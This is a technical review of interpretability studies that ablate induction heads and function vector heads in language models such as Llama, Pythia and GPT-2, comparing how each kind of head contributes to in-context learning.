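Crosbie and Shutova repeated the ablations on seven datasets to test whether the heads that matter for artificial tasks also matter for ordinary classification. In six of them, the model must decide whether a sentence contains an opinion (SUBJ), a comment contains hate speech (ETHOS), a film review is positive (SST-2), a claim follows from a text (RTE), a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WIC), or a pronoun refers to a given noun (WSC). In the seventh, BoolQ, it answers questions about a passage. The labels are "Positive" and "Negative" in SST-2 and "Yes" and "No" in the others.

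A model can do well on many of these tasks without examples. To isolate what the examples add, Crosbie and Shutova define the "ICL benefit" (in-context learning benefit) as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none:

$$B = A_{10} - A_0$$

and report how much an ablation changes it, as a percentage of the intact model's benefit:

$$\frac{B_{\text{ablated}} - B_{\text{intact}}}{B_{\text{intact}}} \times 100\%$$

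Suppose an intact model scores 80% with no examples and 90% with ten, a benefit of 10 points. After an ablation, it scores 79% with no examples and 77% with ten, a benefit of −2 points. The relative change in benefit is (−2 − 10) / 10, a fall of 120%. A fall of 100% means the examples no longer help, and a larger fall means the model does worse with them than without them.

The following benefits, in percentage points, come from the accuracies that Crosbie and Shutova published for Llama. They left out WSC because examples did not help the intact model on that task.

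| Task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| ETHOS | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| WIC | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| RTE | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| SST-2 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| BoolQ | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 | −5.8 | 5.1 |

SUBJ provides the best evidence that the ablation mainly damages the model's use of examples. The intact model barely beats chance without examples (52.6%) and reaches 74.7% with ten. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores cuts this gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads, and leaves zero-shot accuracy unchanged.

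The benefit falls by the largest percentage on SST-2, 113%, but the intact model gains only 2.2 points from examples on that task because it already classifies 92.4% of the reviews correctly without any. The 113% drop is a loss of only 2.5 points, whereas the smaller percentage for SUBJ represents a loss of 14 points. When the benefit is this small, the percentage is too unstable to compare across tasks. For example, the BoolQ benefit of 1.8 points falls by more than 400% in the 3% ablation.

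The benefit from examples, measured as ten-shot minus zero-shot accuracy, can grow even when the model gets worse. When Crosbie and Shutova removed 1% of Llama's heads at random, the benefit on BoolQ nearly tripled because accuracy fell by 5.9 points without examples but only 2.5 points with ten. They checked the two accuracies separately for the induction heads, and removing these heads lowered ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy on every task except ETHOS. One would expect this if the heads serve learning from examples in particular. Removing random heads had no such consistent effect across tasks, although on SUBJ and WIC it also lowered ten-shot accuracy while zero-shot accuracy rose slightly.

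The ETHOS results go against the hypothesis. Llama gains 10 points from examples on this task, and slightly more without its top induction heads. Random ablation reduces the gain by about a quarter. The heads with the highest prefix-matching scores don't appear to be needed for the model to benefit from examples of hate speech when the labels are "Yes" and "No".

Few-shot examples don't improve InternLM2's accuracy on BoolQ and SST-2, so Crosbie and Shutova excluded those tasks. On SUBJ, the benefit from examples falls from 20.3 to 11.9 points without the top 1% of heads and to 9.0 without the top 3%, while the two random ablations leave it at 20.9 and 19.0. On RTE, it falls from 6.0 points to 3.8 and then 2.9, and removing random heads doesn't reduce it. The intact model's benefit on ETHOS is only 0.6 points, so the percentage changes mean little. On WSC, however, removing 3% of heads at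 random reduces the benefit more than removing induction heads does, partly because the random ablation happens to raise zero-shot accuracy.

Crosbie and Shutova say that, on the language tasks, ablation brings few-shot performance close to that of prompts without examples. This is too strong as a general claim for Llama with 1% of its heads removed. Examples still add between 5 and 8 points on SUBJ, WIC and RTE, and ablation removes more than half of the benefit of examples only on SUBJ and SST-2. On WIC, removing random heads instead causes much of the same loss. The results support the weaker claim that the top induction heads contribute more to the benefit than random heads from the same layers, with ETHOS in Llama as the main exception.

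### Labels without meaning

The labels "Positive" and "Negative" indicate what to look for in a film review, even without using the examples. Crosbie and Shutova replaced them with "Foo" and "Bar", so the model must infer from the examples which label goes with which kind of review to answer correctly.

Switching to unrelated labels makes SST-2 a much better test for Llama. With meaningful labels, removing 1% of the induction heads lowers ten-shot accuracy by 2.1 points. With unrelated labels, the same ablation lowers it from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads leaves it at 93.0%. The reviews are the same and the intact accuracy is almost the same, so these heads are important because the model has to learn the labels from the prompt.

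With unrelated labels, removing the top 1% of induction heads also lowers Llama's accuracy on ETHOS, from 70.3% to 51.4%, while removing random heads lowers it to 62.3%. The same ablation did no harm when the labels were "Yes" and "No". On SUBJ with unrelated labels, accuracy falls from 69.8% to 49.7%, compared with 65.2% when random heads are removed. The intact Llama is already close to chance on the remaining tasks with these labels, so an ablation has little room to lower its accuracy further.

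Removing 3% of the heads lowers Llama's accuracy no more than removing 1%. Crosbie and Shutova infer that the heads responsible are among those with the very highest scores. On ETHOS and SUBJ, however, accuracy was already close to 50% after the first 1%, so it had little room to fall. The inference is more convincing for SST-2, where accuracy stays at about 70%. Even there, it doesn't explain why accuracy remains above the roughly 50% expected of a model that had learned nothing from the examples.

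InternLM2 can use unrelated labels on every dataset except WSC. On BoolQ, examples did not improve accuracy when the answers were "Yes" and "No". With "Foo" and "Bar", the intact model gets 80.7% right, which requires learning the labels from the examples. Accuracy falls to 70.1% without the top 1% of heads and 63.6% without the top 3%, while the controls stay at 79.5% and 78.8%. The drop is larger on RTE, from 80.1% to 61.7% and 59.8%.

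The result is different on SST-2, where InternLM2 classifies 94.1% of the reviews correctly with unrelated labels, 93.4% with 1% of its induction heads removed, and 92.3% with 3% removed. Llama's accuracy fell 23 points on the same task. InternLM2 must be learning the meaning of "Foo" and "Bar" from the prompt, and it can do so almost as well without the heads that rank highest on prefix matching, so those heads are not essential in every case. Either weaker induction heads take over, or the model has another way of linking labels to examples.

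### Attention knockout

Removing a head takes away everything it does, so the ablations can't show that prefix matching is the reason these heads matter. Crosbie and Shutova first plotted the attention of Llama's five highest-scoring heads on the word pairs. In the highest-scoring head, the final colon attends mainly to the labels of the examples, and most of all to the correct one. The query word "grape", which Llama splits into two tokens, attends to words that came after other fruits, so the head seems to match categories as well as identical tokens. The attention to labels was clearest in heads from later layers and did not appear in every case.

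They then tested whether this pattern matters by blocking it. Take the short prompt

> cherry rabbit: Foo. couch artist: Bar. grape shark:

and one head from the top 1%. The experimenter sorts the tokens into categories, such as fruit, animal, label and colon. For each token, the experimenter then finds earlier tokens of the same category and marks whatever came directly after them. "Grape" is a fruit, as is "cherry", so the mark goes on "rabbit". For the last colon, the marks go on "Foo" and "Bar", which followed the earlier colons. Finally the experimenter blocks "grape" from attending to "rabbit" and the last colon from attending to the two labels, in this head only, and runs the model. The head can still attend from "grape" to "cherry" or "artist", and all other heads work normally.

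Single letters have no categories comparable to fruit and furniture, so in the letter tasks Crosbie and Shutova applied the rule only to labels, colons and the line breaks between examples. The next table compares the accuracy lost by removing the heads with the accuracy lost by blocking the pattern in the same heads, in percentage points. The four-class task has 20 examples in the prompt and the others have ten.

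| Task | Llama 1%, removed | Llama 1%, blocked | Llama 3%, removed | Llama 3%, blocked | InternLM2 3%, removed | InternLM2 3%, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 31.6 | 26.0 | 39.8 | 32.6 | 15.6 | 26.9 |
| Recursion | 23.6 | 22.8 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 21.0 | 31.4 |
| Word pairs, two classes | 3.2 | 2.1 | 30.0 | 17.2 | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| Word pairs, four classes | 23.1 | 18.5 | 37.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 | 39.9 |

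On the repetition task in Llama, blocking the induction pattern lowers accuracy by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 for removing the heads. The loss therefore comes mainly from preventing the heads from attending to the positions an induction head should attend to. This explanation fits the two-class word pairs less well, since blocking the pattern in 3% of the heads reproduces little more than half of the loss from removing them.

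The knockout also shows that induction heads do more than detect repeated letters in the repetition task. A sequence such as H D H D is itself a small case of [A][B] … [A] → [B], so an induction head could help by detecting the repetition inside the query. Ablating it would then lower accuracy even if the head played no part in learning from the examples. But the knockout in the letter tasks leaves attention between letters untouched and still causes most of the accuracy loss.

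In InternLM2, blocking the pattern does more harm than removing the heads on every task, whether 1% or 3% of heads are targeted. The gap is at most about four points at 1% but exceeds eleven on the repetition task at 3%. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on this particular pattern to function properly. Part of the difference may come from the method. If the last colon gives 60% of its attention to labels and 40% to everything else, blocking the labels makes softmax scale the other 40% up to 100%. The head's output then comes entirely from positions it would normally give much less weight. This may disrupt later layers more than the constant average that mean ablation puts in the head's place. Because a knockout is not simply a milder ablation, the ratio of the two losses is not a reliable measure of how much of a head's work is induction.

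This experiment has no control of its own. Crosbie and Shutova did not block the same positions in random heads, or an equal number of other positions in the induction heads, so some of the accuracy loss could come from disturbing attention in general. The block also covers several kinds of link, so it doesn't show whether accuracy falls because the last colon can no longer attend to the labels or because "grape" can no longer attend to "rabbit". The function vector heads in GPT-J also attend from the last colon to the labels, so this pattern is not unique to induction heads.

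### Limits of the experiments

Crosbie and Shutova list their reliance on prefix-matching scores, a proxy for the mechanism itself, as a limitation. The models tested here also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their parameters. Crosbie and Shutova say they don't know whether induction heads form differently under this arrangement.

They ran the attention knockout only on the artificial tasks, where the experimenter knows which tokens belong to the same category. Film reviews and encyclopaedia passages have no predefined categories, so it is much harder to decide which positions an induction head would attend to. The evidence from ordinary language tasks therefore comes from removing whole heads, and it can't confirm that those heads match prefixes when they help classify a review.

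The study also does not test whether other parts of the model contribute to learning from examples. Crosbie and Shutova point out that no targeted ablation could rule this out, because it tests only the part it disables. Other heads could matter as much or more, and some of the heads they removed could affect accuracy through a second function. Yin and Steinhardt later argued that overlap between induction heads and function vector heads explains much of the drop in accuracy, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that removing function vector heads lowers few-shot scores more than removing induction heads.

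## Induction heads against function vector heads in twelve models

Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by a single score, so they could not separate a head's induction behavior from anything else it does. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head twice, once for induction and once for function vectors, and ablated the top heads in each ranking in turn. They make the strongest case that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads. They released a preprint in February 2025 and presented the paper at ICML that July.

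The two versions make the same main claim. The published abstract states that few-shot learning is "driven primarily by FV heads, especially in larger models", while the preprint uses "depends primarily on" instead of "driven primarily by". Both include the speculation that induction helps a model learn the function vector mechanism during training, but only the preprint adds that this mechanism "ultimately drives ICL".

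### Twelve models and nineteen tasks

Seven of the models belong to Pythia, a family that EleutherAI released for research on how models change with size and training. Four are versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, and the last is Meta's Llama 2. Yin and Steinhardt treat the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads. The last column gives the approximate number of heads in each group.

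| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads | 2% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M | 6 | 48 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 117M | 12 | 144 | 3 |
| Pythia | 160M | 12 | 144 | 3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | 24 | 384 | 8 |
| Pythia | 410M | 24 | 384 | 8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 | 720 | 14 |
| Pythia | 1B | 16 | 128 | 3 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 24 | 384 | 8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6B | 48 | 1,200 | 24 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 32 | 1,024 | 20 |
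| Pythia | 6.9B | 32 | 1,024 | 20 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 32 | 1,024 | 20 |

For the ablations, they randomly split 37 of Todd and colleagues' tasks into 26 for computing function vector scores and 11 for measuring accuracy. They added eight tasks to the second set, for a total of 19. Four of the added tasks are variants of existing ones, and four are "binding" tasks, in which the model has to track which things in a text go together. Each task has 100 prompts with ten solved examples, so average accuracy is measured over 1,900 queries and has a sampling error of about one percentage point.

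The split means that no task is used both to select the heads and to test them, but the two sets still contain similar tasks. For example, English–French and English–Spanish translation were among the tasks used to select the function vector heads, and English–German and French–English translation were among the tests.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by mean ablation and compared the results with those from the intact model and from removing random heads. The findings held when they used zeros or another head's output instead of the mean.

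### How far the two groups overlap

In seven of the twelve models, no head ranks in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function vector score. In the other five, the two top-2% groups share between 5% and 15% of their heads, which is one to three heads out of 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. Two random groups of 20 from such a model would share 0.4 heads on average, or 2%.

The count of seven is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the models have only one or three heads in each group. Sharing one head out of three would already be an overlap of 33%, so these models could not have shown a small nonzero overlap. The evidence that the two groups are mostly distinct comes from the other eight models.

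The groups are also correlated. In most models, the function vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the induction heads rank about as high on function vector scores. If the two rankings were unrelated, both groups would be near the 50th percentile. In a model with 1,024 heads, the 93rd percentile is about rank 72, so a typical function vector head is not among the 20 strongest induction heads but still has a higher induction score than nine tenths of all heads.

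Yin and Steinhardt also report that function vector heads lie in slightly deeper layers than induction heads, and tentatively suggest that function vector heads compute something more abstract. The evidence for this difference in depth is weak. In the preprint's tests, the p-value is 0.02 for Pythia 160M and about 0.05 for GPT-2 and Pythia 410M. The other eight models that allow a test show no significant difference, and in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 the induction heads are deeper.

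### Ablation without exclusion

In the first experiment, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads in each ranking without regard to the other ranking. Removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy the most, and the gap between its effect and that of removing induction heads grew with model size. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova.

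The preprint reports these results only as curves. Accuracy for Pythia 6.9B falls from roughly 0.5 in the intact model to roughly 0.2 after the heaviest ablations. Before ablation, Llama 2's accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.7, and Pythia 70M's is little more than 0.1.

As the share of ablated heads grew, the damage from removing induction heads approached the damage from removing function vector heads, because the larger sets of induction heads also included function vector heads. If function vector heads tend to rank around 72nd out of 1,024 by induction score, removing the top 10% (102 heads) will remove many of them.

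### Ablation with exclusion

To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment while sparing the top heads of the other type. They call this ablation with exclusion. In a model with 1,024 heads, an experimenter who wants to remove 5% of heads by induction score does the following:

1. Rank all 1,024 heads by induction score.
2. Strike from this list the 20 heads with the highest function vector scores.
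3. Ablate the first 51 heads that remain.

If six of the 20 spared heads rank among the first 51, the experimenter ablates the next six heads on the list instead, so the number of ablated heads stays the same. To ablate function vector heads with exclusion, the experimenter ranks heads by function vector score and spares the 20 strongest induction heads.

Removing induction heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy when the top function vector heads were spared. In models above one billion parameters, clearly including five of the twelve, it lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the damage in the first experiment came from removing heads that were both induction and function vector heads, and that a model can learn from examples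 reasonably well as long as it keeps its top 2% of function vector heads.

Few-shot accuracy depends on some heads that are not among the strongest prefix matchers. An account based only on the top induction heads can't explain this dependence, which is better established than the claim that induction heads add almost nothing.

One reason is that exclusion changes very little in small ablations. In the seven models where no head is in the top 2% on both scores, ablating 1% or 2% of heads removes the same heads with or without exclusion, so any difference between the two experiments must come from larger ablations. In the other five models, exclusion replaces only a small fraction of the heads removed in a 2% ablation.

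Overlap between induction heads and function vector heads could explain the large losses Crosbie and Shutova saw after removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B. This would require a few of the ten to act as function vector heads and to account for most of the loss. That is possible, since function vector scores are concentrated in a small number of heads. But Yin and Steinhardt did not study Llama-3-8B, and most of their tasks are quite unlike classifying letter patterns as "Foo" or "Bar".

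They offer three explanations for the conflict with earlier work. Some earlier studies measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, earlier ablations did not control for the overlap between the two kinds of head, and some studies used only small models. They consider the choice of measure the most important. That explanation fits Olsson and colleagues well but not Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, so only the overlap can apply to their results.

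### Heads with both properties

Exclusion measures what induction heads contribute when they are not also strong function vector heads, but not how the shared heads contribute. Suppose a hypothetical model has an accuracy of 60% when intact, 45% without its top induction heads, and 58% when the experimenter spares the shared heads. Random ablation also gives 58%. The shared heads then account for about 13 points. Yin and Steinhardt would attribute those points to the heads' function vector behaviour, but the numbers would be the same if the heads helped by induction.

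A high function vector score does not rule out that a head is an induction head, because any attention pattern could produce the helpful output. A head could attend from the last colon to "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Lima", as an induction head would, and use them to output the information that the answer is a capital, as a function vector head would. An attention knockout on the shared heads could help separate the two roles.

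The plots for Llama 2 suggest that the two types of head also depend on each other. The lowest accuracy is around 0.2 without exclusion, but no curve falls below 0.3 with exclusion, which spares just 20 heads of the other type. The worst damage therefore required removing top heads from both rankings, possibly because each group can partly make up for the loss of the other.

### The random control

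The random ablation used as a control may remove some of the top function vector heads, which weakens the comparison with induction heads. The preprint describes the control as randomly sampled heads and does not mention sparing the top function vector heads. If the sample is drawn from all 1,024 heads, a 20% random ablation removes about 205, including on average four of the 20 strongest function vector heads. The induction ablation with exclusion removes none of those 20. If the two ablations lead to the same accuracy, the induction heads may have contributed about as much as those four function vector heads and the other randomly removed heads combined.

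The problem is small at 2%, where a random draw removes fewer than one of the 20 on average. Larger ablations have a second problem, because few heads match prefixes strongly. Removing 20% of heads by induction score soon uses up the induction heads and then removes others that barely match prefixes. The induction curve would drift towards the random one even if the first few heads had mattered. The induction curves are therefore most informative over the first few per cent of heads removed.

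The main control also does not match the number of induction heads in each layer, whereas Crosbie and Shutova's does. In an appendix, Yin and Steinhardt draw the control heads from one layer at a time, for layers 5 to 14. If a layer has too few heads, they remove all of them and take the rest from other layers. This shows how much the result of a random ablation depends on the layer, but it does not match the number of induction heads in each layer either.

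### The reverse pattern for token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with exclusion and measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either type of head had little more effect than removing random heads. In models above 345 million, removing induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew.

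The heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy differ from those that matter most for predicting late tokens better than early ones. A plausible reason is that long texts repeat names and phrases, which an induction head can complete, whereas the answer to a short few-shot prompt is usually a word that has not appeared in it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a study of models trained to copy less, accepts the finding.

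Thus the induction heads that seem unnecessary for few-shot accuracy in the larger models do affect those models' predictions. This rules out the simplest explanation for a null result, that the ablation disabled nothing important.

Two details make the token-loss results harder to interpret. In Llama 2, the plotted values fall to about −2 nats, so after some ablation the model predicted the 500th token far worse than the 50th. This looks more like general damage to the model than the loss of a particular skill, and the preprint does not discuss it. Yin and Steinhardt also describe replacing each ablated head's output with its average over the few-shot tasks, which may be a poor substitute in ordinary text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, which repeated the protocol in 2026, used averages over natural text for this measure.

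### The trend with scale

In Pythia 70M, removing either type of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. The difference grew with model size, and in the largest models removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong forms of universality, the idea that different neural networks learn the same mechanisms. If they are right, researchers can't assume that an explanation found in a small model also holds for a large one.

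Part of the trend arises because larger models have more accuracy to lose, which can widen the gap between two ablations. Pythia 70M answers little more than 10% of the queries correctly, so no two ablations can differ by more than about ten points, while Llama 2 has more than 60 points to lose. Expressing each loss as a share of the intact model's accuracy would remove some of this effect. The smallest model also has just one head in each group, which is too few to establish how either type behaves.

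Yin and Steinhardt found that the scores themselves do not follow the same trend. Induction scores are similar across model sizes, though the maximum rises slightly and the average of the top 2% falls slightly as size increases. Function vector scores show no clear trend. The highest, about 0.12, are in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have unusually wide heads for their size (256 and 128 dimensions). Yin and Steinhardt suggest that wider heads produce stronger function vectors, but this can't explain Llama 2's low scores. Its heads are as wide as those of Pythia 6.9B, yet its highest score is below 0.02, compared with about 0.05 for the Pythia model.

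Scores this low make the ranking of heads more sensitive to noise, so the top 2% is a less certain choice. The heads still have a clear joint effect. When Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors built from the top 2% to prompts with shuffled labels, every model except Pythia 2.8B regained most of its normal accuracy. In Llama 2, task information is probably spread over many heads that each contribute a little.

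Llama 2 is the closest relative of Llama-3-8B among the twelve models, but its individual function vector heads are the weakest among the large models. This limits what the study can contribute to the dispute with Crosbie and Shutova. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that differences in architecture may explain the low scores and leave the question to further experiments.

### Induction heads that become function vector heads

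The Pythia models come with checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads at eight checkpoints in all seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rose sharply at that point, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training.

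Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the final function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and they found no heads that had changed in the other direction. Head 17 in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B, for example, has a high induction score early in training, which then falls as its function vector score rises. This one-way pattern is less surprising because there were hardly any function vector heads to change during the first tenth of training.

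The paper considers two explanations. One is that induction is an early version of the function vector mechanism, and models stop using it once they have something better. The other is that the heads keep performing induction but combine it with another mechanism, so their attention spreads over more kinds of position and the induction score falls.

Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation. They argue that if the useful heads combined both mechanisms, removing function vector heads without significant induction scores should do less harm than it does. But the exclusion spares only the top 2% of induction heads, so a function vector head at the 93rd percentile for induction is still ablated. Such a head may match prefixes only weakly, since scores fall off quickly below the top, but its rank alone does not show that it has stopped matching them. Their argument against combined mechanisms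 is therefore weaker than they suggest.

A head may also keep helping with induction after its induction score falls. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) removed heads that had lost the induction pattern during training in models with about one billion parameters. Some of these heads had come to attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it, and removing them still impaired the model's ability to complete repeated sequences. The study did not look at function vector heads.

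The first explanation also doesn't account for function vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training, as Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge. If induction were a necessary first step, function vector heads should not form in models that learn to copy less, but *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that they still do.

Across the checkpoints, few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector scores started to rise. Yin and Steinhardt accept that induction heads may be responsible for this first improvement, but they did not report ablations at the early checkpoints, which would have tested this directly.

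### Does the choice of heads favour function vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt select function vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers, which the ablations also measure, but select induction heads only by where they attend. One would therefore expect ablating function vector heads to lower accuracy more, even if both mechanisms were equally important. Using separate tasks for selection and testing guards against choosing heads that happen to suit particular tasks, but it does not remove this advantage.

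This objection follows from the design, and how serious it is depends on what the study is meant to answer. Selecting heads by their effect is reasonable for finding which heads a model needs in order to answer few-shot prompts, and the study shows that a small group of such heads exists. But it makes the comparison uneven as a test of which mechanism the model uses. A more even comparison would rank prefix-matching heads by their effect on few-shot answers and remove the top of that list.

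*Causality ≠ Invariance* illustrates how much the heads identified depend on the ranking criterion. It ranks heads once by function vector score and once by how consistently their output represents a concept across prompt formats. The two rankings favour similar layers, but their top 20 heads have next to no overlap. The paper also strengthens the case for function vector heads by showing that their effect is not specific to one prompt format. It identified the same heads when it inserted outputs from open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones.

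Shuffling the labels also biases the function vector score. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) draws on earlier work that divides learning from examples into recognising which labels are possible and learning which inputs go with which labels. Prompts with shuffled labels still show which labels are possible, so a head that helps only with recognising them would have little to restore and would tend to get a low score, even though an intact model might need it.

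The induction score may miss heads that take part in induction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped heads by the connections between their weights, then ablated the group that contained the known induction heads. Removing the whole group eliminated nearly all of the model's ability to continue repeated sequences, while the five heads identified by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of it. The other heads in the group had almost no effect when removed alone. If the model also relies on such backups for few-shot prompts, ablating the top-ranked induction heads would underestimate induction's contribution. Ablating up to 20% of heads should remove some of the backups, but only those with fairly high prefix-matching scores.

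The induction score also does not measure copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training examples that strengthened them. In that paper, a probe based on prefix matching alone identified those examples less well than a probe of the whole head. A ranking that included copying might therefore select a somewhat different set of induction heads.

Tests on random tokens can't detect heads that copy meanings instead of exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) calls these concept induction heads and distinguishes them from function vector heads by moving each type's outputs from one translation prompt to another. Outputs from concept induction heads changed the translated word's meaning, while those from function vector heads changed its language. Removing function vector heads also greatly reduced accuracy on the study's vocabulary tasks, which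 the paper attributes to the model losing information about which language to answer in. A correct translation needs both the right meaning and the right language, so the model may still use some form of induction to find the word even if removing function vector heads lowers accuracy.

Other heads besides function vector heads also carry information about the task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too large, such as 1 + 1 = 3. It found a group of heads that together cause the model to add one, through a mechanism that resembles induction but passes on an operation instead of a token. In Llama 2 7B, none of these heads were function vector heads. An experiment that ranks heads only by prefix matching and function vector score does not identify them as a separate group, and may include them among its random controls.

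## Models trained in ways that change their reliance on induction heads

The models that Yin and Steinhardt compared come from three families, which differ in training data and architecture as well as size, so the comparison can't show why induction heads matter more in some models than in others. Three research teams have since trained models from scratch. Within each study, the models are the same size, share most of their training, and differ mainly in one thing the researchers changed. This lets researchers examine whether a model's dependence on induction heads is a fixed property of transformers or a result of its training.

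### Growing and looping layers

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first is an ordinary transformer with three billion parameters and 36 layers of 16 attention heads each.

The second model started with only four layers and grew. At intervals during training, the team duplicated the middle four layers, until this model also had 36. An eight-layer model, for example, becomes

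$$[0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7]$$

where each number is the old layer whose weights the new layer starts with. From then on the copies train independently.

The third model is looped. It has 28 distinct layers but runs the middle eight twice in every pass, so it also applies 36 layers. It has about 2.45 billion parameters.

Growing a model multiplies its heads along with its layers. In the finished grown model, ten of the twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores descend from two heads that already matched prefixes strongly when the model had four layers. The grown model's top heads have higher prefix-matching scores and lower function vector scores than the ordinary model's. The looped model ends up close to the ordinary one on both scores.

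Kapl and colleagues then applied mean ablation with exclusion, removing between 1% and 20% of the heads, or 5 to 115 out of 576. In the looped model, a head in the repeated block counts twice, and the team could ablate it in one run of the block and leave it working in the other. They tested each model on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Instead of few-shot accuracy, they measured F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "New York" and the model answers "York", it scores two thirds.

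For the few-shot tasks, they replaced a head's output only at the last token of the prompt and at each token of the answer. In the prompt about capitals, an ablated head could not contribute at the final colon but would still work normally at "Tokyo" and at the earlier colons. The experiment therefore does not measure anything induction heads contribute while the model processes the examples.

Removing function vector heads lowered F1 more than removing induction heads in all three models, in agreement with Yin and Steinhardt. But when larger fractions of heads were removed, removing induction heads lowered F1 more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The paper plots these effects as curves and doesn't state their size.

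This difference could have more mundane explanations. The grown model starts with a higher F1 than the ordinary model, so its score has further to fall. That can't explain the looped model's result, because its F1 is close to the ordinary model's. The grown and looped models might also be more sensitive to losing any heads. The team ablated random heads, using three random sets for F1 and sixteen for token loss, but didn't subtract the effect of doing so when comparing the models. However, on running text, removing function vector heads did less damage in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one at most token positions, which is evidence against a general sensitivity to losing heads.

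Kapl and colleagues got that result by removing 9% of the heads and recording how much the loss rose at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads. The harm from removing function vector heads then largely levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. Removing induction heads eventually did more harm in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary model.

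Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference does not show that they matter more for predicting text. Kapl and colleagues reproduced the finding in all three models, including the ordinary one, where function vector heads matter more for predicting text. Both results can hold because the token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Suppose that removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both positions, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.15 at the 500th. Removing induction heads then lowers the difference by 0.10, while removing function vector heads leaves it unchanged despite raising the loss more at both positions.

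The evidence that growing and looping increase a model's reliance on induction heads comes from the comparison at three billion parameters. The team also ablated heads in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. At those sizes, the importance of function vector heads relative to the ordinary model varied. Each model was trained only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap between models.

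### Adding copying exercises to the training data

Induction heads get stronger as models grow, but Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen them deliberately in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, with short artificial snippets mixed in. A forward snippet is 20 random tokens, a separator and the same 20 tokens again, so training on it rewards induction.

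For each size, they trained four models: one with forward snippets, one with snippets whose second half runs backwards, one with a random mix of both, and one on natural text alone. A snippet preceded half of the texts at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All four models trained for the same number of steps at the same sequence length, so they used equal compute, and the snippets replaced some of the natural text.

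Sabry and Belz then zero-ablated what they call the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. No layer in these models has more than 24 heads, so 2% is less than half a head, and they rounded up to one. This removed 12 of 144 heads in the smallest model, 30 of 480 in the middle one and 30 of 720 in the largest, or about 4% to 8% of all heads. For the random-head control, they removed one random head from each layer.

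The table shows average accuracy with ten examples on 19 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, and how much each ablation changed it. The changes are percentages of the intact model's accuracy, not percentage points.

| Size | Training data | Intact accuracy | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Natural text only | 5.3% | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13B | Forward snippets | 4.1% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
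| 0.13B | Backward snippets | 3.8% | −5.3% | +5.3% |
| 0.13B | Both | 5.2% | −19.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.5B | Natural text only | 9.6% | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5B | Forward snippets | 7.8% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 0.5B | Backward snippets | 8.4% | −8.3% | −1.2% |
| 0.5B | Both | 10.4% | −12.5% | 0.0% |
| 1B | Natural text only | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1B | Forward snippets | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
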